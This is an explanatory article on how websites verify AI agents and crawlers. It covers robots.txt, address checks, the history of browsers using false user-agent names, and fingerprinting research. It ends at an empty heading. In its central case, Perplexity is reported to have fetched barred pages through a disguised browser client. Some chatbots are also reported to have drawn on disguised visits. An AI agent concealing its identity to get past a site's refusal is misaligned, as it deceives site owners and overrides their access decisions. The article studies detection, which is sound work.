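# Why AI agents misidentify themselves, and how their identity can be verified

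## How a website tells who is visiting

An AI agent is software, directed by an AI model, that reads web pages or acts on websites for someone. Websites also receive visits from crawlers, programs that fetch many pages automatically for a search index, an archive or AI training. Many websites now have per-agent rules, which treat a visitor according to its name or the name of its operator, the company or person that runs it. For instance, a newspaper may admit Google's search crawler but block one that gathers text to train AI models. To apply these rules, a site must know which agent is visiting. The web's basic protocol offers little help, because a program that requests a page supplies its own name and can give any name. Some agents identify themselves as something else. Site owners, standards bodies and filtering companies have responded with checks that range from looking up a network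 address to verifying a cryptographic signature.

### What one request gives away

Suppose a person asks ChatGPT whether a museum opens on Mondays, and ChatGPT sends a program to read the museum's page. That program is the client, and the museum's computer is the server. The client looks up the museum's domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses, and opens a connection. The server receives the client's network address, which it uses to send the reply. The client cannot easily fake this address, because the reply would go to someone else. But it can route its traffic through another machine, in which case the server receives that machine's address.

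Next the two sides agree on encryption. The client starts by sending a list of the methods and options it supports, and this list varies between networking software. The website can therefore often tell Chrome from a short script before either requests a page. This is one basis of fingerprinting, recognising software by its technical and behavioural traces instead of by the name it sends.

The client then sends the request itself, along with descriptive lines called headers. One header, the user-agent string, states what software the client is. *RFC 9110*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) current standard for web requests, gives the example `CERN-LineMode/2.15 libwww/2.17b3`, which lists a program and its version, then a component and its version. OpenAI's program puts `ChatGPT-User/1.0` in its string. The standard discourages clients from using other products' names, but nothing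 in the protocol checks the string against the software that sent it. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) calls such strings "trivially spoofed". Another header, From, is where a robot's operator should leave an email address in case of trouble, but the IETF warns servers not to use it for access control.

After the page arrives, the site can also use the client's behaviour as evidence, including whether it runs the page's scripts, how soon it requests another page, and how it scrolls and clicks. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site that logged addresses, timing, encryption settings, headers, mouse movements and keystrokes for every visit. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sorts what a site can observe into four classes: the declared string and other headers, the network address and its reputation,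 the technical traits of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time. Commercial filters use all four. The client describes itself only in the first class, so the site has to draw inferences from the other three.

The site's operator cannot see what happens to the page afterwards. It may reach one person who wanted to know about Mondays, or it may go into an archive or a training set. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) notes that web requests in general have this limit, because the server receives a request without seeing the end user behind it.

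### robots.txt and the companies that filter traffic

A site that wants to keep some automated visitors out usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of its domain. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in 2022. The file pairs names with rules. This one bars OpenAI's training crawler from the whole site and lets everyone else in:

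```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

A compliant crawler downloads the file, looks for its own name, uses the asterisk group if its name isn't there, and obeys the most specific rule for the page it is requesting. The crawler carries out these steps itself, and its operator picks the name it looks for. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309*, the text of the standard, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that a site that needs to control access should use a real security measure.

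A US federal court took the same view. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken the law against circumventing copyright access controls because GPTBot had allegedly ignored the publisher's robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused to let the publisher amend its complaint, reasoning that the file restrains a bot only if the bot's creator chooses to heed it. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling interprets only one section of copyright law and leaves open whether ignoring the file could count as trespass or unauthorised access to a computer.

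Many sites make the request anyway. About 13% of some 670,000 sites in a September 2026 sample have rules for named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Such rules are far more common among news publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. When these sites named an AI crawler, they almost always barred it from the entire site.

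A site's own server can enforce its rules by refusing requests, but many sites leave this to an intermediary, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that filters traffic for many sites. The visitor's connection reaches the intermediary first. The intermediary examines it, compares it with traffic seen elsewhere, and then passes it on, sets a test such as a CAPTCHA, or sends back an error. A site can therefore allow a crawler in its robots.txt while its intermediary blocks the same crawler. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt and these filtering services separately. One intermediary's settings can also determine what an agent may read on a great many sites. Bots make roughly 57% of web requests, according to a Cloudflare count reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* in 2026.

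### Checking Googlebot by its address

A filter that checks only the user-agent string will admit any visitor that puts "Googlebot" in it. Google (2006) described a two-step check that site owners can use to detect such impostors, which relies on the network address being harder to fake than the name.

Suppose a visitor claiming to be Googlebot sends a request from the address 66.249.66.1. The site first does a reverse DNS lookup to find the name for that address, and gets `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`. It then does a forward lookup to find the address for that name, and gets 66.249.66.1 again. The addresses match, so the request came from Google. The reverse lookup alone wouldn't prove this, because whoever controls a block of addresses can write the reverse records for it. An impostor could therefore make its own address point to a name ending in googlebot.com, but it couldn't change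 the forward record, which is in Google's own domain.

In 2006 Google recommended this check instead of a public list of addresses. Google now publishes lists too, and a site can automatically compare incoming addresses with them. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its crawlers and fetchers, and Anthropic also publishes a list. An agent that states its name is called a declared agent, and it becomes a verified agent once the site confirms that name by address or signature.

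The check proves that a request came from a certain company's machines, but not that the company started it. For example, Google tells sites to accept three domains, including googleusercontent.com, but some addresses that resolve to that domain carry fetches that a Google Cloud customer's website started for its own users.

Identifying bots by address also suits large operators better than small ones. Nottingham notes that a bot on rented cloud machines loses its reputation when its address changes, and that it can be blocklisted for something another tenant did from the same address. These weaknesses are part of the reason to have agents sign their requests, so that their identity no longer depends on an address.

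### Crawlers, fetchers and agents in the user's own browser

Address checks work well for Googlebot because it runs on Google's machines and does Google's work. Many AI clients fit that description less well. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes between crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build a search index, assistants that fetch a page on demand, and browsing agents that carry out tasks. Browsing agents need to be divided further by whose machine they run on.

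| Kind of client | What sets off a request | Examples | Address the site sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | The operator's own schedule | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | The operator's |
| Search crawler | The operator's own schedule | Googlebot, OAI-SearchBot | The operator's |
| On-demand fetcher | A user's question | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | The operator's |
| Hosted browsing agent | A user's task | Google-Agent, Claude-Agent | The operator's |
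| Agent in the user's browser | A user's task | Claude for Chrome, Comet | Usually the user's |

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt binds an on-demand fetcher. OpenAI writes that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user started the action. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that the company's earlier documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the agents the file governed. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, for the same reason. Anthropic applies it to all three of its bots, including Claude-User. The argument for an exemption is that the fetch stands in for a person opening a link, and nobody expects a person to consult robots.txt. A publisher can reply that a person would have seen the page and its advertisements, whereas the fetcher takes only the text.

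The agents in the last row of the table, which work inside an ordinary browser on the user's computer, cause the most trouble. Wang and colleagues explain that many browsing agents send a generic user-agent string because they use browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and that agents running locally connect from home networks. Their user-agent strings and IP addresses therefore look exactly like their users'. They may also have access to their users' accounts. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) reports that a browser agent can reach stored credentials, email and financial accounts, among other things. A shop therefore sees a known customer, logged in from the usual IP address. During a single visit, the customer may have typed the search, the agent may have compared the results and filled in the form, and the customer may then have pressed "buy".

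The visitor in the shop example was a bot and a human in turns within one session. Nottingham calls the opposition between the two "likely an unhelpful binary", and Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. Cloudflare has a stake in the argument, since it sells bot filtering and is developing alternatives to the old kind, but the shop example supports it. The distinction is still useful for some purposes. A site that sells advertising needs to know whether a person saw the advertisement, and one that studies its audience wants to exclude automated visits. These questions are about a particular page view, so they can be answerable even when the visitor can't be classified as a bot or a human.

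### Four questions inside "identity"

Much of the confusion goes away once "identity" is split into four questions. Is the request automated? Which software sent it? Who operates that software? Who is the software acting for?

For a verified Googlebot, the site can answer all four questions: the visitor is software, it is Googlebot, Google operates it, and it acts for Google. If the museum's visitor comes from an address on OpenAI's list, the museum can answer the first three questions but can't tell whom the agent acts for, though OpenAI may know which account asked about Mondays. When an agent runs in the user's browser, the shop can tell from the login whom it acts for, but the user-agent string and the address wrongly suggest that no software is acting. If someone runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, the operator and the user are the same person, so the third and fourth questions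 have the same answer.

No check in general use settles all four. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter, which governs the work on signed requests, covers authenticating the agent but expressly excludes authenticating its end user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent* is part of a directory that records whether a bot's operator controls it directly or end users can steer it. A site can learn from this that there may be a user, but not who the user is.

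Sites often need answers to fewer questions than they might ask. Nottingham observes that a site can stop a client that sends too many requests just by recognising the behaviour, without knowing the client's name or the company behind it. But to keep a list of approved or banned bots, the site must tie each bot to a real-world entity. Each further question reduces someone's privacy, and the fourth reduces the user's.

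### Concealment, impersonation and silence

An agent can misidentify itself through concealment, impersonation or silence. In concealment, an automated client presents itself as an ordinary person's browser, hiding that it is automated. In impersonation, a client uses the name of another operator's agent, as when a scraper calls itself Googlebot. It discloses that it is automated but misstates its software and operator. In silence, the client gives no name. The local browser agent falls between silence and concealment. Its Chromium string correctly identifies the browser but omits the agent controlling it, so whether the string is misleading depends on whether one thinks the agent should have been disclosed to the site.

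If a website treats visitors differently based on the names they give, but cannot check those names, visitors can get better treatment by dropping a name the site disfavours or falsely using one it favours.

Chen and colleagues found that about one site in five refused a declared AI agent but would have served it if it had presented itself as a browser, which gives operators a reason not to declare their agents. According to Cloudflare, some large operators still identify themselves because they value predictable access more than being hard to trace, while others avoid identification because they expect a block, want anonymity or act for end users. Operators with a good reputation also have reason to protect it. If a scraper misbehaves while calling itself ClaudeBot, the site may block Anthropic's real crawler for requests it never sent.

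## The browser user-agent string: thirty years of false names

Browser makers used false names long before AI agents existed. Nearly every browser today sends a user-agent string that begins with "Mozilla", the code name of a Netscape browser from the 1990s. Websites used the name to decide which browsers got better pages, so the makers of other browsers copied the favoured names.

### How every browser became "Mozilla"

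An early popular browser, NCSA Mosaic, sent strings such as `NCSA_Mosaic/2.0 (Windows 3.1)`. Netscape's competing browser, code-named Mozilla (short for "Mosaic killer"), sent `Mozilla/1.0 (Win3.1)`. Unlike Mosaic, it could display frames, which split one window into several pages. According to WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*, webmasters began checking the string and sending frames only to "Mozilla", a practice developers call browser sniffing.

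Microsoft started out with an honest name. Pike (2015), in *User Agents of Change*, gives the string of its first browser as `Microsoft Internet Explorer/1.0 (Windows 3.1)`. Sites sent it the plain pages, which made it look worse than Netscape, and Microsoft soon switched to this:

```
Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 95)
```

*A brief history of the User-Agent string* reports that even Internet Explorer 1.0 used the Mozilla name. Firtman, in *Microsoft Browsers User Agent history in 25 years*, agrees with Pike that version 1.0 did not, and dates the change to version 1.5. On either account, Microsoft was using the Mozilla name by version 1.5.

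The next favoured name was Gecko, the rendering engine of Netscape's successor Mozilla and later of Firefox. A rendering engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Konqueror, a Linux browser, had an engine of its own called KHTML, and sites that looked for Gecko gave it poorer pages. Its developers added the words "like Gecko":

```
Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Konqueror/3.2; FreeBSD) (KHTML, like Gecko)
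```

Opera let users choose from a menu whether the browser identified itself as Internet Explorer, Firefox or Opera.

Apple built Safari from KHTML and launched it in January 2003 with "like Gecko" in its string. A web developer complained in *Beware of the Leopard* (2003) that Safari was not much like Gecko, and that scripts testing for Gecko would now match Safari by mistake. Dave Hyatt of the Safari team replied that they had tried other strings, but any that resembled neither Internet Explorer's nor Gecko's made a significant portion of interactive pages malfunction (quoted in Willison, *Surfin' Safari*, 2003). The team picked Gecko because they wanted sites to treat Safari as a standards-compliant browser.

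Google then built Chrome on WebKit, Apple's version of the KHTML engine, and wanted the pages that sites sent to Safari. Chrome's first string, shortened here, therefore contained the whole line of descent:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (...) AppleWebKit/525.13 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/0.2... Safari/525.13
```

### One Edge string, part by part

In 2015 Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which had a new engine, EdgeHTML. Microsoft (2015) published Edge's user-agent string under the heading "An ever-growing pack of lies", a phrase it took from a web standards discussion. The table lists the parts of the string in the order they appeared.

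| Part | Apparent meaning | True of Edge in 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| `Mozilla/5.0` | Netscape 5 | No. Netscape never released a version 5 |
| `Windows NT 10.0` | Windows 10 | Yes |
| `AppleWebKit/537.36` | Apple's engine | No |
| `KHTML` | Konqueror's engine | No |
| `like Gecko` | Resembles Firefox's engine | Only loosely: both followed web standards |
| `Chrome/42.0.2311.135` | A particular release of Chrome | No |
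| `Safari/537.36` | Apple's browser | No |
| `Edge/12.10136` | Edge, version 12 | Yes |

The only name missing from the string is Internet Explorer. Sites were still sending Internet Explorer users old workarounds that newer versions no longer needed. Microsoft reported that it fixed "a huge number of issues" just by changing the string, because sites then sent modern pages that its existing Internet Explorer 11 engine displayed without trouble. This is good evidence that the name was causing the problem, since the engine had not changed. Some sites learned to recognise Edge by its real name but sent it the old Internet Explorer code anyway.

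Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. The Register's *Vivaldi opens up an exciting new front in the browser wars* (2019) printed the new string, which ended in `Chrome/81.0.3992.0 Safari/537.36 Edg/81.0.367.0`. The Chrome part was now nearly true, but Microsoft misspelled the browser's own name as "Edg". Opera had done the same with "OPR" when it moved to Chromium. *User Agent Changes*, by Vivaldi, which makes another Chromium browser, explains that neither company wanted sites to confuse the new product with the old one. Users often report the misspellings as bugs.

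### Why the names stopped carrying information

Each time, developers wrote a rule for a browser's name because that browser could do something others couldn't. When other browsers caught up, nobody changed the rule, so the makers of those browsers adopted the favoured name. Once several browsers used the name, sites could no longer learn much from it, and developers looked for some other part of the string to check.

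Even a version number can cause a browser to be misidentified. In 2013, Microsoft removed "MSIE" from Internet Explorer 11's string and adopted Firefox's version format, `rv:11.0`. Nine years later, Firefox was approaching version 110, whose string would have contained `rv:110.0`. Sites including Best Buy and CVS told Firefox users to upgrade to a modern browser, probably because their scripts treated any string containing `rv:11` as Internet Explorer. *Remember when the IE 11 User-Agent forced Mozilla to freeze…* (2022) describes how Mozilla left the number at `rv:109.0` while the real version went up.

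Mozilla had already frozen another part of the string in 2010. Firefox used to include its build date, as in `Gecko/20041108`, and every year some sites broke at the first update after New Year. Mozilla's developers argued about the date in dwitte's bug report *Freeze UA build id for Firefox branded builds*. A script on a US Federal Aviation Administration site, for example, checked for `gecko/2003`, `gecko/2004` and `gecko/2005`, so it failed to recognise anything newer. One developer said it had taken five years of emails to get the site to stop. Shortening the date was also risky, because sites had broken when Mozilla once lengthened it by adding the hour.

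Mozilla froze the date in Firefox's user-agent string at 1 January 2010 for every release. One participant in the discussion called this "insanely stupid" and wanted to remove the date altogether, arguing that site owners would fix their scripts quickly if a hundred million users had trouble. Mozilla's *Final User Agent String for Firefox 4* announced the freeze and said the date would be removed in the next major release, but it was still there in Firefox 110, more than twelve years later.

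Apple had a similar problem in 2025, when it jumped from iOS 18 to iOS 26. Many sites did not treat 26 as higher than 18, according to Fulgham (2025), in *Revise frozen Safari UA iOS version to 18_6_2 (from 18_6)*. Safari on iPhones now permanently reports the last iOS version before 26. The freeze also removes a detail that sites could use for fingerprinting. But it seems to have distorted the statistics of StatCounter, a company that estimates software use from web traffic. Its data showed remarkably few people adopting iOS 26, and *Possible Inaccuracies in StatCounter's Safari-Based Version Number Reporting* gives the frozen number as the likely reason.

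### Vivaldi drops its name

Microsoft added false names to Edge's string but kept a recognisable version of the real one. Vivaldi went further in December 2019 and removed its name from the string it sent to most sites.

Many of the bug reports Vivaldi received had little to do with its code. WhatsApp's web version and Microsoft Teams blocked the browser, Google Docs displayed a warning, and Netflix suggested installing Silverlight, an old Microsoft video plug-in. To test whether the browser's name was the cause, Vivaldi's developers changed one letter of it, to "Vivaldo" or "Vxvaldi", and nothing else. If a site then worked, it had been reacting to the exact word "Vivaldi".

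Vivaldi had been keeping a list of sites on which to hide its name, but it could never find them all. It switched to listing the sites that would get its real name, which were its own sites and four small search engines. Every other site would get a string identical to Chrome's. Vivaldi accepted that this would remove it from rankings of browser popularity, a real disadvantage for a small browser because web developers partly use those rankings to decide which browsers to test.

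Vivaldi calls some of the blocking mistaken and some of it "more nefarious", noting that several of the companies involved make competing browsers. The misspelling test shows that a site has a rule for the name, but not why someone wrote the rule.

### Fewer details and deliberately meaningless brands

Google has since changed what Chrome's string contains, mainly for privacy. The old string included the phone model and exact software versions, which help a site recognise the same person again. Chromium's *User-Agent Reduction* records how Google removed these details in stages, finishing with Android in May 2023. Google's *Prepare for Chrome's user‑agent reduction* shows that the device part of the string for a Pixel 7 running Android 13 changed from `Linux; Android 13; Pixel 7` to `Linux; Android 10; K`.

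Every Android phone with the reduced string now reports Android 10 and the model "K". The string still shows the current browser name, main version and type of operating system. It also keeps the old false names because too many sites depend on them.

A site that needs more detail can ask for it through User-Agent Client Hints, a separate set of headers that Google's engineers proposed. The browser sends its brand and main version by default, and the site can request such things as the exact version or the device model. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, the draft specification from a web standards community group, acknowledges that browsers have "real incentives" to lie about their brand, because sites block by name. Its answer is to have each browser send several brands, including one that means nothing. MDN's *Sec-CH-UA header* has this example from Opera:

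```
Sec-CH-UA: "Opera";v="81", " Not;A Brand";v="99", "Chromium";v="95"
```

"Chromium" identifies the browser's family, so a developer can write one rule for the whole family. " Not;A Brand" is meant to break badly written rules. Its wording and position change over time, so a script that expects a fixed list, or always reads the first entry, soon fails and its author has to fix it. Chromium's developers say the purpose is to discourage blocklists and other assumptions about browser names. The idea comes from network protocols, where it is called GREASE. The draft recommends giving many users the same meaningless brand, since a unique one would identify its user.

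This works against careless rules, but a site can still refuse Opera by searching the list for "Opera", or by refusing every list that lacks "Google Chrome". The incentive for browsers to hide their names seems to remain. In 2026 Vivaldi still leaves its name out of both the string and the hints by default, except on about half a dozen partner sites, though desktop users can add it to the hints.

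Other browser makers have doubted that a tidier format would help. In the W3C's review of the proposal, *User-Agent Client Hints & UA Reduction* (2021), Mozilla's Henri Sivonen argued that the messiness of the old string had been "a feature rather than a bug". Chrome had benefited from looking like Safari, and Safari from looking like a Gecko browser. A more structured header could make it harder for the next newcomer to do the same. In the WebKit bug report *Implement User-Agent Client Hints* (2022), Michael Catanzaro called honest branding "a trap to encourage websites to discriminate against you". He wanted every WebKit browser to give only "WebKit" as its name.

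As of 2026, Chrome and Edge support user agent client hints but Firefox and Safari still do not, according to Web Platform DX's *User agent client hints*. It puts usage at about 78% of page loads, based on Chrome's statistics. The specification is still a community draft and is not on the W3C standards track. The old cycle has already begun again with the new header. dholbert's *Firefox doesn't send the sec-ch-ua HTTP header* describes a site that fails in Firefox because its server requires the brand header. The site works even if the header's value is empty, and one suggestion in the discussion is for Firefox to send a dummy value.

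### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A company launching an AI agent faces much the same choice as Microsoft did in 1995. If sites treat the agent worse when it gives its real name, its users suffer from the first day, and changing the string takes almost no effort. Asking companies to be honest probably won't be enough, since web standards already discouraged false names while browser makers were adding them. As Vivaldi's use of Client Hints shows, a new format for the name doesn't help much either unless it changes how sites treat those who use their real names.

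Researchers can also use Vivaldi's misspelling test to find out how many sites refuse AI agents by name, by changing only the client's name.

A webmaster who sent frames only to Netscape had nothing against people using Internet Explorer. When Microsoft copied Netscape's name, its users got a page their browser could display, and the site lost little beyond some accuracy in its visitor statistics. A publisher that blocks an AI agent, however, may well want to keep its articles from that agent, and a false name then defeats the purpose of the block. But some sites may have blocked Vivaldi on purpose, and some block AI agents by accident, for example when a filtering company's settings contradict the site's own robots.txt. The browser history helps to excuse getting around accidental blocks, but it offers little support for getting around deliberate ones.

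Browser makers were also fairly open about their false names, and Microsoft, Mozilla and Vivaldi all explained their strings in public. Anyone who knew the conventions could find "Edge" at the end of Edge's string, and detection software still separates the true parts from the false ones. An agent that sends an unaltered Chrome string, as Amazon complains Perplexity's Comet browser does, can't be identified from the string. Neither can Vivaldi, but a site that mistakes a Vivaldi user for a Chrome user is still right that a person is browsing.

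Instead of checking a browser's name, web developers can test whether it supports a feature before using it, as Microsoft and Vivaldi both recommend. A publisher can't run a similar test to find out who operates an agent. It can limit requests without knowing the agent's name, but that won't stop an agent that reads slowly.

The privacy changes to browser strings make disguise even easier. Millions of people now send the same few strings, so a bot that copies one of them is harder to distinguish from real users. WICG's draft says there is "some truth" in this worry, but argues that it doesn't justify making everyone else easier to identify.

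## Perplexity's undeclared crawlers and how disguised agents are recognised

Perplexity runs an AI search service that answers users' questions from web pages it finds. Its two declared agents are PerplexityBot, a crawler, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages on demand. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the company of also using an undeclared client that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken someone else's traffic for Perplexity's.

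### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare started investigating after customers complained that Perplexity still seemed able to get their content, even though they had barred it in robots.txt and set firewall rules to refuse both of its declared agents. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the firewall rules were working on the pages in question.

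Perplexity could have got the content indirectly, for example from a search index or from another site that had copied it. To rule this out, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that outsiders could not discover. Each domain's robots.txt disallowed all automated visitors, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared agents. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their content in detail.

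According to Cloudflare, Perplexity first requested pages under its own name. When a site refused, a second client requested the same content but identified itself as a common browser and used IP addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list.

Sometimes Cloudflare blocked the second client too. Perplexity then drew on other websites for its answer, which was vaguer and lacked the details of the original page. This is a useful control because the details disappeared when the disguised client lost access. It also shows that the disguise helped Perplexity give its user a better answer.

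The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that it was barred, and stopped. When the team removed the rule from robots.txt and served a block page instead, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other client made a follow-up request. The block page result is more important because operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to on-demand fetchers, but a block page is plainly a refusal.

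In an earlier independent test, reported in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), ChatGPT's fetcher also requested robots.txt first and stopped if the file barred it, although it skipped the file on one visit that the researchers hadn't prompted. Cloudflare's comparison may now be out of date on robots.txt, since OpenAI's documentation has an exemption for ChatGPT-User. Perplexity is far from the only company whose fetchers reach barred pages. The 2026 figure in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access.

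Outside the test, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity-User and attributed another 3 to 6 million to the undeclared client, across tens of thousands of domains. By these figures, the undeclared client made between 11% and 23% of the combined requests.

Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation. It sells bot filtering, and it used the post to explain which of its products stop the undeclared client. A month earlier, it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for content, according to *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025). The accusation that a well-known AI company was getting around blocks was good publicity for stronger ones. Cloudflare's interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, but it doesn't make the test less informative.

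### Perplexity's reply and what the evidence settles

In Perplexity's first response, reported by CyberScoop, spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called the post a "sales pitch", said its screenshots showed that "no content was accessed", and said the bot "isn't even ours".

Perplexity then said that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for other companies, for Perplexity's own. It said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. That would be at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic. Alternatively, Perplexity suggested, Cloudflare had wanted publicity and had singled out one of its own customers. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* also quotes this remark. Perplexity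 also argued that a fetch made for a user isn't crawling, which is a separate question from whether the fetch took place.

Harrison points out that Perplexity first said the bot was not its own, then said it sometimes was. The two statements are compatible if Dwyer meant that BrowserBase owned the browser. But the owner of a site that has refused Perplexity probably doesn't care whose browser Perplexity uses to return. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) objected that Perplexity's reply never explained why a generic browser name appeared when a site disallowed the declared agents.

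If Cloudflare described its test accurately, Perplexity's service obtained pages that its declared agents were barred from. Unrelated BrowserBase customers had no reason to visit an unlisted domain just when someone asked Perplexity about it. Dwyer's statement that no content was accessed is also hard to reconcile with Perplexity's answers, which described the content.

The volume of disguised requests is much less certain. Cloudflare says it recognised the undeclared client by machine learning and network signals, but it hasn't published the details. If that fingerprint matched BrowserBase's browsers in general, Cloudflare would have counted requests from many of BrowserBase's customers as Perplexity's. Perplexity could therefore have disguised some of its fetches, as Cloudflare says, even if most of the 3 to 6 million requests weren't its own, as Perplexity says. In its post, Cloudflare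 doesn't give the number of domains or questions in its test or include any request logs. The only source for Perplexity's figure of 45,000 is Perplexity itself. BrowserBase's records would probably show how many of the requests were Perplexity's.

Perplexity fetched the new domains in the test because somebody asked about them. This is evidence that it disguised its on-demand fetching, but not that it disguised crawling in the usual sense, which means collecting pages in bulk.

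A site owner made a similar accusation in June 2024. He had barred Perplexity in robots.txt but found that it could still summarise his article, and according to Harrison, the site's logs showed visits from an automated browser that didn't give Perplexity's name. His account makes Cloudflare's finding more credible because he had no filtering product to sell. Harrison also quotes Perplexity's chatbot conceding that it shouldn't have written the summary, but this is very weak evidence because a language model generally can't observe how the company's servers fetched a page.

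### From the delisting to 2026

Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added signatures of the undeclared client to its rule for blocking AI crawlers, which free customers can also use. It said its paid bot-management system had already scored all of the client's traffic as automated, and that the client couldn't pass its challenges. Corral and colleagues expected Perplexity's behaviour to change as soon as the post was public.

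An independent test gives some idea of whether it did. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting client a different version of the facts. If one client read that a painter grew up in New York and another read Los Angeles, a chatbot that later answered Los Angeles must have drawn on the second client's visit. The researchers left the sites open for two months, then questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. Eighteen returned facts that could be traced to a particular client.

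Perplexity's answers contained facts served to PerplexityBot and to Googlebot, but none served to clients with generic browser names. ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar did repeat facts that only such clients had received, and Kimi's answers included facts served under a range of browser names. The researchers also used robots.txt to bar all bots from ten of the sites, and after two weeks Perplexity's answers about those sites no longer contained traceable facts.

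This counts slightly in Perplexity's favour, but the study did not repeat Cloudflare's test. Its sites were open at first, so PerplexityBot could read them without a disguise. Later they relied on robots.txt alone, with no firewall. The result would be the same whether Perplexity had stopped using its disguised client or was keeping it for sites that block its declared agents.

The Googlebot matches point to another way around a block. Those requests came from Google's own network, so nobody was impersonating Googlebot, and Seiden and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were using search results. If a publisher blocks Perplexity by name, Perplexity may still get its content through Google, and the publisher could prevent this only by also leaving Google's index.

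Perplexity also has a browser, Comet, whose agent works on the user's own computer. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent seven browsing agents to a test site. Cloudflare stopped requests from Perplexity-User, but Comet completed every task. Comet's requests looked like a browser's from the start, so it didn't need to retry under another name.

### Looking for contradictions

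Suppose a client identifies itself as Chrome on a Mac. The site can't confirm this directly, but it can check whether the other details of the visit are consistent with it. The encryption settings usually expose a simple script posing as Chrome, but an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome passes that check, so the site needs other evidence. Scripts on the page can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. They can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

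An agent's behaviour can contradict the identity it claims. Wang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut, instead of Cmd+V.

Some agent software has a "stealth" mode that changes what the browser reports about itself. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that such modes often made agents easier to detect, because the altered details no longer matched the ones left unchanged.

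Researchers can train a program called a classifier instead of writing a rule for every contradiction. They record many visits whose source they know, and the classifier learns from these which combinations of traits go with which kind of visitor. They then test it on visits it hasn't seen. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the classifier misses members of a group or puts outsiders into it.

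### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They tested ChatGPT Agent, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 records. The researchers extracted 418 browser and device features and 50 behavioural features from each visit. They trained their classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

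With the browser features alone, the classifier scored 0.82. It mainly struggled to distinguish Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which gave identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac because the fingerprint mostly reflected the computer. Perplexity alleged this kind of confusion in the BrowserBase case, where one company's browsers serve many clients.

Behaviour separated the visitors almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. People moved the mouse in continuous curves, whereas every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it would click. Some agents pasted text into forms. Those that typed mostly left only a few milliseconds between keys, much less than the students did and with less variation. When Skyvern had more than 20 characters to enter, it inserted all but the last 20 at once and typed the rest.

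In the trial with Cloudflare's free tools, FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers had trained FP-Agent on the same agents doing the same tasks, and the free tools seem to rely largely on the names that bots declare. But the trial still shows what a small site using the free tools could expect in 2026.

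### "Whose Agent Are You?": six frameworks, 30 people and three crawlers

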